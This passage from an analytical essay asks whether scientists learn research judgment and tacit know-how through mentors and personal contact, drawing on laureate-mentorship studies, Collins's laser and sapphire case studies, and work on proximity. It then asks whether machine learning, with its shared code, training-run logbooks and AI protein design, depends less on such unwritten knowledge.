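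All this testimony comes from people who succeeded, and they cannot know how they would have done under another mentor. Tracing prizewinners back to their mentors also makes a famous mentor look more effective than he was, because it leaves out the students who did not win. Robert Woodward, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, has 213 recorded students and students' students, only one of whom won a Nobel Prize.

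### Selection and patronage

Zuckerman's interviews also suggest a different explanation, that able students and able mentors seek each other out. *Identification of successful mentoring communities* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports her finding that most laureates had chosen their mentors carefully and later chose their own students just as carefully, generally before either person had won the prize. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, found the same mutual selection in two case studies from Cambridge. Such selection would make laureates cluster together even if the mentors taught their students nothing.

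Chariker and colleagues studied a mentoring network of 57,831 scientists, 402 of them Nobel laureates. Laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants than other scientists did. To test whether this clustering was a coincidence, they reassigned the prizes at random 1,000 times and compared the results with the real network. The comparison makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. But they had predicted the clustering on the grounds that mentors and students choose each other, so it cannot show that mentors teach anything.

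A mentor's name can also help a student. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Robert Merton drew from Zuckerman's interviews the theme that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for their work. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student would get too little of the credit. Past winners can also nominate people for the Nobel Prize, as the newsletter 1440 points out, and they may favour their own academic descendants.

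In *Teaching the Unteachable*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, cites a count in which 155 of 503 laureates had studied under another laureate. He accepts that selection and influence explain part of this pattern, but thinks the figure is high enough to suggest that apprentices learn something no laureate has managed to put in a book. One reader replied that he was underestimating selection, because students of laureates almost always show great promise beforehand. The count alone cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how often equally able students of less distinguished mentors become laureates.

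### Comparing similar mentors

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to estimate that missing number using data on 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not, using 11 attributes such as field, citations, number of students and university rank, all measured before the prize. Mentors with equally good records should attract equally good students, but the future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences.

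These ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4 with controls for other differences between the students and mentors. It is hard to tell which figures are more accurate, because one of the controls is how often other scientists cited the student's work. Good teaching may have increased those citations, and controlling for them would then remove part of the effect.

The two groups of students took first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years after graduation, the students of non-winners had better records, with 37 citations a year against 28, but after that the future prizewinners' students did better. So the future prizewinners do not seem to have picked students who were already visibly ahead. They may have taught their students to work on problems whose importance takes time to emerge, which would explain the delay. A mentor's growing reputation could also have helped former students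 later. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same ratios among students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. This rules out the prize's influence on their first jobs, but not a famous mentor's support later on.

A more basic weakness of their matching is that it assumes students could tell mentors apart only by their records. A student who has talked to two professors may well notice which one has better ideas, and Zuckerman's laureates apparently recognized good mentors before those mentors had won their prizes. Choosing a mentor with good taste takes some taste, and no comparison of publication records can determine how much of it a student already had and how much she learned from her mentor.

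Ma and colleagues suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, including how to select problems and frame questions. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that people convey it best face to face. But the study did not measure tacit knowledge, and Ma and colleagues call for research that does.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, measured a different outcome, how many students a mentor's students went on to train. They compared the real academic family tree of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 with randomly rewired versions of it. Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected from the rewired trees. When the mentor trained ten or more, students who graduated in the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than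 expected, and those who graduated in the last third trained 31% fewer.

The last students of prolific mentors apparently didn't benefit from their mentors' decades of extra experience, though they should have if the mentors were mainly passing on judgment. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that the mentors may have spent less time on each student as the years went on, or that ambitious students may have sought them out early. Their data cannot distinguish these explanations, though Ma and colleagues also found less success among students of mentors with many students, and among a mentor's later graduates.

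Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had one mentor as doctoral students and another as postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more to the researchers' success than doctoral mentors, and researchers who combined the ideas of both mentors did better. Selection may account for some of the difference, because postdoctoral supervisors can consider applicants' doctoral work before taking them on.

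### When the professors were gone

The best way to rule out selection would be to assign students to mentors at random, but Ma and colleagues say this could harm the students' careers. Something similar happened in 1933 and 1934, when the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors because they were Jewish or politically suspect. Göttingen lost ten of its 17, while many departments lost none. Students already at Göttingen had chosen a great department and were suddenly in a much weaker one, for reasons unrelated to their ability.

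Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' work from before the dismissals, and then compared how student outcomes changed in departments that lost professors and in those that did not. This removes any fixed difference between departments, as well as anything that affected all German students in a given year. He estimated the effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation:

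| Outcome | Average for all students | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are large, and the students' own talent is a much less plausible explanation for them than in the other studies. The persecution of Jewish students does not explain the results either, since leaving those students out made no difference.

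However, Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, so his estimates include the effects of lectures, seminars and other good students. Students also lost contacts when professors were dismissed, which may explain some of the effect on becoming a professor. A professor who had fled to Turkey could do little to help a former student get a post in Germany. Times Higher Education reported that the dismissals did most harm to students whose own supervisors were highly cited. This suggests that individual mentors mattered, but a highly cited supervisor's recommendation was presumably worth more too. Even if all of the effect came from teaching, the lost professors might have taught mathematics rather than how to choose mathematical problems.

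None of these studies measures research judgment itself. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) counts a scientist as having survived in academia if she trains at least one student within 25 years. *Finding the right fit* measures researchers' satisfaction with their assigned mentors and finds that, of the similarities it examined, being the same gender matters most. Prizes seem closer to a measure of taste, but according to *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, nobody has established whether they go to the best research, and they go increasingly to a small network of elite scientists and their students. In a direct test, students would choose between pairs of possible projects before and after working with a mentor, and researchers would then carry out both projects in each pair.

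### How a mentor might train taste

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors newcomers to the field, thinks that taste isn't mystical and that people mostly learn it. He describes it as partly an intuition, a quick sense that an idea is promising or an anomaly is worth pursuing. People train this intuition much as developers train a neural network, by seeing many examples and finding out how they turned out. But research supplies few examples. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, while learning whether the project was a good idea can take months.

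A mentor can judge a student's research decision at once. Nanda compares asking a mentor to learning from labelled examples, and doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning. Suppose a doctoral student starts two projects a year and eventually learns whether each was a good choice. In five years, she gets ten verdicts. If she also takes two decisions a week to her mentor for 40 weeks a year, she gets 400 more over the same period. Nanda advises students to predict the mentor's answer before asking, find out why if it differs, and restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees with the summary.

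The mentor's 400 answers are opinions, though, unlike the ten verdicts, which are results. If the mentor picks the better of two directions 70% of the time, a student who copies him perfectly will also be right 70% of the time. A student may do better if his mistakes are random, because she can learn the pattern in his answers without the mistakes. If he is consistently prejudiced against some kind of work, she will probably learn that too.

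Nanda distinguishes intuition from explicit knowledge of the field, such as how the models work, what the standard techniques can show and which questions are still open. This knowledge lets a researcher explain her gut feeling or overrule it, and he thinks it is much easier than intuition to learn from papers. This is one experienced mentor's impression, not a measurement. If he is right, text already provides much of what a model would need, but little of the practice in making decisions.

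Yudkowsky describes teaching an apprentice, Marcello, who was better than him at mathematical proof but had learned in competitions, where somebody else decides which problems matter. "You can pedal as well as I can," Yudkowsky told him, "but I'm still doing ninety percent of the steering." Yudkowsky struggled to explain why a proof had missed the important insight and why they should start again from another angle. So they worked through problem after problem, and he hoped that Marcello would pick up the rhythm.

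### Feedback or imitation

Marcello got feedback on his proofs, but he also watched his mentor decide what to do next. How much students learn in each way matters a great deal for language models. If students learn mainly from feedback, a model could learn from anything else that reliably distinguishes good decisions from bad ones, including its own experiments. If they learn mainly by imitating conduct that nobody writes down, such as how long a mentor persists with a failing idea or which papers he puts aside after a glance, public text is a poor substitute for a mentor.

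The mentorship studies weakly suggest that students learn judgment more from feedback than from imitation. Ma and colleagues found that students did worse when their mentors had more students. The number of students should matter less if they learned mainly by imitation, because thirty students can watch the same professor in a group meeting, but he has to comment on their decisions one at a time. The study also found more success among students who worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. These students may have learned something general enough to use elsewhere. They may equally have been more capable to begin with, or have received more credit because nobody could attribute their work to the mentor.

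To the extent that laureates' students succeeded because they were already talented or because their mentors' connections helped them, their success is not evidence that a model needs a mentor to learn research judgment.

Some of what students learn from mentors is easy to put into words. Zuckerman's laureates remembered being advised to work on important problems and not on endless detail. That advice is in print and will appear many times in a language model's training data, but the data doesn't show the mentor applying it to one student's half-finished project. An answer such as "drop it, the effect is too small to build on" takes a few seconds to type, so developers could pay experienced researchers for thousands of them. But each answer would be of little use without a record of the results the researcher was looking at and the other projects the student could have done.

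## What know-how passes only through personal contact?

Established researchers also learn from one another through personal contact, usually a few visits or phone calls instead of years of supervision. The classic evidence that print cannot replace this contact comes from scientists who tried to copy a laser. In the 1960s, gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the electric current that powers them tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. This "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser sent the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Anyone who had already built one could build another of the simplest kind in a few days.

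*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, two run by the government and five in universities. He found them by asking at each laboratory who else was building one. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department, checked grant applications and searched citations, but found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on.

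Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The builders had plenty to read. Most of the British scientists first heard that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June, and about 13 papers a quarter went on to cite it. Some builders also had preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or phoned one that already had a working laser, or had sent or received staff. Builders twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

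One reason was the electrical lead mentioned earlier, which Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. Successful builders often did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a second laboratory found impossible. A third filed the shape roughly from templates and a fourth used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

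Builders also withheld some of what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities saw one another as competitors and would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything.

Collins's study shows that the articles of the time were not enough to build a laser from, but a better article might have been. The early articles served mainly to establish who had built the laser first. A later one gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it when Collins wrote, though its first step was to phone the authors and check the tolerances. Collins went further than this evidence supports, concluding that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate, and that scientists acquire them much as they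 acquire a language. He later said that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, so somebody could have written it down.

### The sapphire measurements

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a harder case. A crystal rings like a bell when struck, and its quality factor, Q, is higher the more slowly the ringing fades. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting size after

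t = Q/(πf) seconds.

Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q, meaning that its vibrations die away slowly, for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. At 40,000 vibrations a second, the ringing would take 53 minutes to fade to about 37% of its starting amplitude at the Moscow value and less than seven minutes at the Western one.

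In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They got no high values, but Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it and never got above about 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had watched him work. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford, using American sapphire and without any of the Russians present.

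Most of the skill lay in hanging the crystal from a thread without letting energy leak away. Checkhov used fine silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread very short. He greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He also saved time on trial runs by pumping out less air. A book by the Moscow group, published in English in 1985, had already recommended a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread touches the crystal, and it included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. A language model trained on the book would have the same difficulty working out which of the many details mattered.

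Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists in person:

| Kind | Why nobody states it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The expert is keeping a secret, or the journal has no space | How a rival laboratory damages mirrors with its laser |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | How short the thread should be |
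| Ostensive knowledge | People can show it but have no exact words for it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised knowledge | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Keeping the laser's lead short |
| Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge | People do it without knowing how | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language |

He found no sign that the fifth kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of science. A scientist can write down the first two kinds once she is willing and knows what to include. She can write down the fourth once somebody discovers that it matters.

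The Glasgow group said they learned patience above all. They used to accept a value when several runs in a morning gave the same result, whereas Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed it. Knowing when to stop is part of research judgment. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium–neon laser also takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did.

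Collins proposes that papers should report how hard an experiment was. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader could infer from these figures that two failures are a poor reason to give up, because they will happen 73% of the time if each run has a one-in-seven chance of working even when the experimenter does everything right. A few sentences in each paper could therefore supply part of what Glasgow learned from visits spread over about a year. Glasgow might also have replicated the Russian results without the visits, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had done so independently.

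The laser and sapphire studies both concern experiments with a clear sign of success. A working TEA laser, for example, could make the laboratory wall smoke. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, they can't use the result to tell whether someone has copied an experiment properly, a problem that Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between this idea and Collins's account of tacit knowledge, which treats skill as something that people really have or lack. Choosing a research problem is usually more like these disputed experiments, because there is no clear sign that a researcher has chosen well. The two studies are therefore better evidence about how people learn to carry out an experiment than about how they learn which one to do.

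### Invisible colleges

An invisible college is an informal network through which researchers hear of one another's results before publication. Derek de Solla Price used the term in 1963 for groups of scientists who meet to cope with the volume of literature, and the sociologist Diana Crane mapped such groups in a 1972 book, using questionnaires and citations. Collins objected that these methods detect only what scientists can put into words and remember hearing. One theoretical physicist admitted that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. Collins also drew on Mark Granovetter's argument that new ideas tend to reach a group through weak ties, such as distant acquaintances, which are the contacts people are least likely to list.

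The laser builders hardly formed a research community. The British government's defence laboratory was well ahead of the others and helped most of them. Among the other six laboratories, eight of the 15 possible pairs had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them about one another, they arranged no new contacts. One laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 on a problem with its electrodes because it did not talk to another that had solved it. Where researchers compete, a lot of unpublished know-how does not spread between laboratories, even when a phone call would be enough to pass it on.

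### Does it help to be close?

If know-how passes mainly in person, researchers should benefit from working near each other. Thomas Allen of MIT found in the 1970s that engineers talk less to colleagues who sit farther away, and he returned to the subject in *Architecture and communication among product development engineers* (1997). But organisations often seat people together because they need to talk, so the pattern does not prove that distance itself reduces conversation.

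Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, got around this problem by studying laboratory moves forced by asbestos removal. The Jussieu university campus in Paris had to clear asbestos from its buildings from 1997, and over 17 years laboratories moved in five waves, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini compared pairs of laboratories before and after the moves, using 39,527 publications. Pairs that ended up in the same building became about 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. Their collaboration had not been rising before the moves, which suggests that they had not arranged the moves to suit existing plans.

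Moving laboratories apart had no significant effect on collaboration overall, though the estimates are imprecise. If laboratories had needed to be close to pass on know-how, joint work should have declined. Catalini thinks that proximity mainly helps researchers find each other. The benefit was concentrated among pairs whose earlier papers had little overlap in topics or references, and who were therefore less likely to meet at conferences. He also cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which scientists randomly assigned to the same room for a 90-minute session became 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. They could have discovered a shared interest in that time, but could hardly have learned a craft. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy also concludes that proximity matters for starting a relationship and much less for maintaining one.

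One of Catalini's results fits this explanation less well. Neighbouring laboratories gradually cited more of the same literature, even in papers they did not write together, and laboratories that moved apart came to cite less literature in common. Neighbours seem to influence what researchers read, which is part of research taste. But a recommendation to read something is easy to write down, and the resulting citations are public.

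Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, compared remote and local teams using 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing its references, as if it had replaced them. Among teams in a single city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% when the members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. After controlling for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5%.

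The difference in who did what was larger. In 89,575 papers that listed each author's contribution, the same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% in remote ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that early ideas need conversation in person because they are hard to put into words. But a team may also bring in a distant specialist for her technique after it has chosen the question. She would have no part in conceiving the research, even if its ideas were easy to explain by email.

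In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) followed teams that kept the same members while at least one moved to another institution. After the move, a team was about two percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, when the average likelihood was roughly 10%. In the 2010s, this penalty faded and then reversed. That conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found a penalty in every period, but the team members Chen and colleagues followed already knew each other. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better technology, such as video calls and shared documents, and found that being together mattered less where broadband was better. If they are right, colleagues now say online much of what they once had to say in person, and software can record it.

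Collins is more sceptical. He told Physics Today that remote conferences work reasonably well as long as people already know each other, and that science depends on trust, which develops in small groups that meet in person. In his small surveys during the pandemic, scientists seemed to become less satisfied with remote meetings over time.

### Talk between AI companies

Researchers at AI companies have more ways to share what they know than the laser builders did. They change employers, chat privately with former colleagues, appear on podcasts and post on social media. Judging by the laser study, the most know-how should spread when researchers change employers, because someone who has made a method work also brings habits that she would not think to mention. A post or an interview is more like the note in *New Scientist*, from which British physicists learned that the laser worked but not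 how to build one.

That kind of news can be valuable by itself, because competitors learn from it that persisting is worthwhile. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about the method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published a paper describing its training and two approaches that had failed. Four months is quick, but the interval doesn't show whether DeepSeek learned from hints and conversations or mostly worked out the method itself. The laser study also included signs of independent invention. A French and a British laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. To find out which explanation is right for AI methods, someone would have to ask employees at each company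 where each detail came from, as Collins did in the laser study, and those with confidentiality agreements might not answer.

Some of this talk is already public text in the form of posts, and software can easily transcribe podcasts. Private chats and the conversations that follow a change of job remain out of reach. Public statements are also a biased sample, because people know that competitors are listening. One laser scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth", and a researcher on a podcast has at least as much reason to leave things out.

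Public talk also tends to lack questions from someone who is trying to make the method work, and those questions often reveal unstated details. When the American laboratory phoned to check the tolerances in the laser article, only the two parties heard the answer. When researchers release their code today, users often ask such questions on the project's public page, where anyone collecting training data can read the replies.

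## Does machine learning depend less on tacit knowledge than laboratory science?

The laser builders had to reproduce a physical object from a description of it. A machine-learning researcher who wants to repeat a colleague's experiment can often download the code, the data and every setting, then run the experiment without any manual skill. If machine learning keeps that much of its knowledge in files, a language model should be able to learn more of it than of chemistry or biology.

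Laboratory protocols often depend on unrecorded conditions. Bisht and colleagues cite reagents that behave differently depending on the supplier, and published protocols that work only with undocumented adjustments. Suppose a chemist develops a synthesis during a dry winter, and another group fails to reproduce it in a humid summer. The chemist left humidity out of her protocol because it had never varied enough for her to notice that it mattered. Code leaves less room for such omissions, because a computer needs an explicit instruction for everything it does. Code can still behave differently with another version of supporting software, but researchers can package the whole computing environment and share it with the code.

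### Frictionless reproducibility

The statistician David Donoho thinks this ease of copying explains much of AI's progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that the field advanced quickly because researchers share their data, share code that anyone can rerun from start to finish, and compete in public challenges, where everyone works on the same task and a leaderboard ranks the scores. He calls this combination frictionless reproducibility, and argues that other methods might have done as well as deep learning if researchers had worked on them in the same way.

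Donoho explains what each practice contributes by describing what happens without it. Netflix once offered a million dollars for better film recommendations and supplied the data, but entrants did not generally share their code, so others could not build on it. In much clinical research the patient data are private, so researchers cannot compare methods on a common dataset. When researchers share data and code but have no common task, nothing focuses their efforts on improving the same result. With all three practices, someone can run another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and publish the new version for others to change.

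Donoho says that when researchers used to share only part of their work, people who tried to repeat a computation kept discovering undocumented steps and undisclosed human decisions. Code that runs from start to finish has to include those steps. He also thinks the new habits have changed which abilities researchers admire. When computing was difficult, researchers saw it as a sign of insight if someone could work out in their head what a calculation would probably show. Younger researchers would rather just try it, and good judgment about what to try is worth less when trying takes little effort.

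This is strong evidence that machine-learning researchers need little tacit knowledge to repeat one another's work, at least when they share everything. It is weaker evidence that they need little tacit knowledge to make good research judgments, because rerunning a program reproduces the result of every decision in it without explaining why anyone made those decisions. Donoho himself warns that a winning entry may be "a set of random tweaks with no rhyme or reason".

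Research done on a computer can still be hard to reproduce. Psychologists also analyse their data with code, but *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced. Machine learning's advantage seems to come largely from common tools and a habit of sharing, which other fields could adopt.

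### When it pays to write things down

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offer an economic explanation for why some fields write down more than others. They set aside knowledge that nobody could express and ask why people leave so much of the rest unwritten. Their answer, as Kimble explains it in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, is that people weigh the costs of codifying knowledge against the benefits.

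Most of the effort in writing down tacit knowledge goes into creating what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook, the shared vocabulary and rules that people need to understand a written message. A new field may have to invent its concepts before anyone can write a usable manual. Once a codebook exists, adding to it takes much less effort and copying it takes almost none, although someone has to keep it up to date. Machine learning began with a very good codebook, because programming languages are exact and researchers have to write the code anyway to run their experiments. A chemist has to do extra work to describe how she stirs a flask, and her description will still be less exact than code.

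Cowan and colleagues also warn that observers can mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. Members of a research group may know their codebook so well that they never open it, and a visitor who never sees it used may conclude that it doesn't exist. A language model may have been trained on that codebook.

Kimble doubts that one can always separate the part of a skill worth writing down from the rest. When Xerox tried to manage its employees' knowledge, it focused on how it thought the work should be done and overlooked informal practices that later proved vital. He also points out that competitors can imitate written knowledge more easily.

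Whether a lesson is worth writing up can therefore vary within one field. If a lesson takes five days to write up and saves each reader a day, it is worth writing up once more than five people will use it. Thousands of people can use a lesson about training a small model, but only a few organisations can use one about keeping ten thousand chips running together, and they are often competitors of the company that learned it.

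### What happens in a large training run

Some organisations have published records of large runs anyway. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a language model with 175 billion parameters on 992 chips, and the team also released its logbook. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's loss began to climb out of control, they lowered the learning rate and went back to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in training) from which two internal measurements looked healthy. They also tried a simpler training algorithm but switched back when progress soon stalled, an abandoned attempt that most papers would leave out.

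Hardware for large training runs can be as unpredictable as a reagent from an unfamiliar supplier. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) traces most of its hardware failures to faulty chips, which did not always produce an error code. Each restart gave the team a new, anonymous set of machines, so they could not keep a list of suspect ones. They learned to run large matrix multiplications at the start to expose bad chips. They also found that many monitoring tools record only a sample of the measurements and can miss a sudden jump in the loss.

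The most detailed recent record comes from the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi, which released the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for six models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the institute's engineers turned part of their judgment into a rule. Every half hour, a program checks the recent losses. If the loss is above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarts training from a checkpoint shortly before the trouble began. These thresholds suit one run, and engineers must change them if the normal range of the loss shifts.

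The rule was not always enough. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500 but kept failing at almost the same place until it was restarted from step 196,000. The loss then began to jump again about 300 steps after the point of the first jump, and once more near step 200,520. Training restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the problem only when restarted from step 200,000. The team deliberately put no limit on repeated restarts, because they alert an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back". Both successful rollbacks are on record, but the team gives no rule for deciding how far to roll back next time.

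Experience from one run may also mislead people about another. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that in the institute's previous model, the vast majority of these jumps came in the first 40% of training. In the new runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% of them did. Small experiments can mislead too. The team forecast that the training data mixture that worked best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be the worst of three for a 32-billion-parameter model.

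People who train models say that ordinary papers omit most of this practical knowledge. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide by Hugging Face, which builds and hosts open models, says that published reports show only what worked and leave out the late-night debugging. Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. *L4* (2025), a study of failures in large-scale training, found that 89.9% of cases required someone to analyse the logs in detail by hand.

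But these complaints come from people who are now writing the missing knowledge down. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from several projects and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn how to handle unstable training. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory, teaches students how to prepare trillions of words of training data and tells them that the file system is the slow part. Steinmueller argues in *Economics of knowledge codification* (2022) that the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge moves as recording technology improves. In machine learning, software already records most of what happens in a run, so secrecy is often the main obstacle to learning from it. Donoho noted in 2023 that the large companies, apart from Meta, often shared neither data nor models, but he expected the open community to catch up. K2-Horizon shows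 that some open teams now train large models, but it cannot show what the companies with the largest runs have learned.

### Choosing the problem

Easy copying does not help researchers decide what to work on. In Donoho's scheme, a challenge supplies the task along with the data and the score, so someone must already have chosen the task. Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing a problem means weighing its importance, its difficulty, the needs of the field and the available resources in ways that are hard to capture in formal rules, and nothing in their description is specific to laboratories.

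Good shared tools can also distort researchers' choice of methods and problems. Donoho suspects that researchers favour deep learning partly because its code is more polished, although older methods based on decision trees make more sense for many ordinary tables of data. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues (2026), which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6%. The range probably narrowed partly because AI works best on problems that already have plenty of data. A model trained on these papers to choose research problems might learn to choose those that suit existing tools and data.

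### Written down or easy to check?

A published mathematical proof contains the whole argument, so a reader with the right background can check it without visiting its author or owning any equipment. AI systems have also had some of their greatest successes in mathematics. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that by August 2026, agents were solving several problems a month from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. We would expect this if AI advances first in fields where everything is written down.

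However, we would expect the same pattern if AI advances first in fields where answers are easy to check. A quick check supplies the score that reinforcement learning needs, and it lets an agent discard a bad attempt and try another. Mathematics is both well recorded and easy to check, so we cannot tell from its proofs which advantage matters more. This matters for research taste, which people seldom write down and which takes a long time to check. Recording more decisions should help a great deal if missing text is the main obstacle, but if slow checking is, a faster way to find out which decisions were right would help more.

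Fields with only one of the advantages make a better test:

| Activity | Is the expertise written down? | How quickly can one check an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | The argument is, but usually not how anyone found it | Seconds, with a proof checker |
| Playing Go | Only partly | At the end of the game |
| Arguing a philosophical thesis | The argument is | Experts may never agree |
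| Making a new battery material | Only partly | Months for one attempt |

The example of Go supports the view that checking matters more. Strong players cannot fully explain how they recognise a good position, yet AlphaGo Zero became better than any human by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It could quickly check who had won each game, which made up for the missing text. But a computer can simulate millions of games of Go quickly and exactly, and no laboratory can do the same with experiments.

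Philosophy could provide evidence for the other view. Its arguments are written out as fully as proofs, so if text were enough, AI should be making comparable progress there. But philosophy has no agreed way to check an argument, which also makes progress hard to measure. The history of AI in mathematics is more informative. By 2020, mathematicians had published an enormous number of proofs, but language models were still poor at mathematics. Since then, developers have built much larger models and trained them on problems with checkable answers. Complete text was clearly not enough by itself, though the larger models may also have learned more from the same text.

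### Claude designs proteins

Protein design is a useful case because its final check takes weeks in a laboratory. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design small proteins that would stick to particular target proteins. The models had up to 48 hours and produced 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 worked, and there was at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of the designs worked, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Two of the targets were new enough that Claude could not draw on published successes, and it succeeded against both. None of its 90 designs for a large, flexible bacterial protein worked.

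Anthropic's staff still chose the targets, wrote the instructions, approved requests for network access, fixed problems with the computers and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran specialised design programs and selected the best candidates. This work needed no manual skill, and people had already chosen the problem.

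The result shows that AI can succeed in an experimental field without waiting for experiments, since Claude received no laboratory results while it was designing. That counts against the idea that an agent must be able to check its answers quickly, although Claude did have a fast substitute in programs that predicted whether each design would bind. It also had a lot of written knowledge, including a collection of papers and instructions of about 30,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of a book. Anthropic could find out which mattered more by removing the papers and instructions in some sessions and the prediction programs in others.

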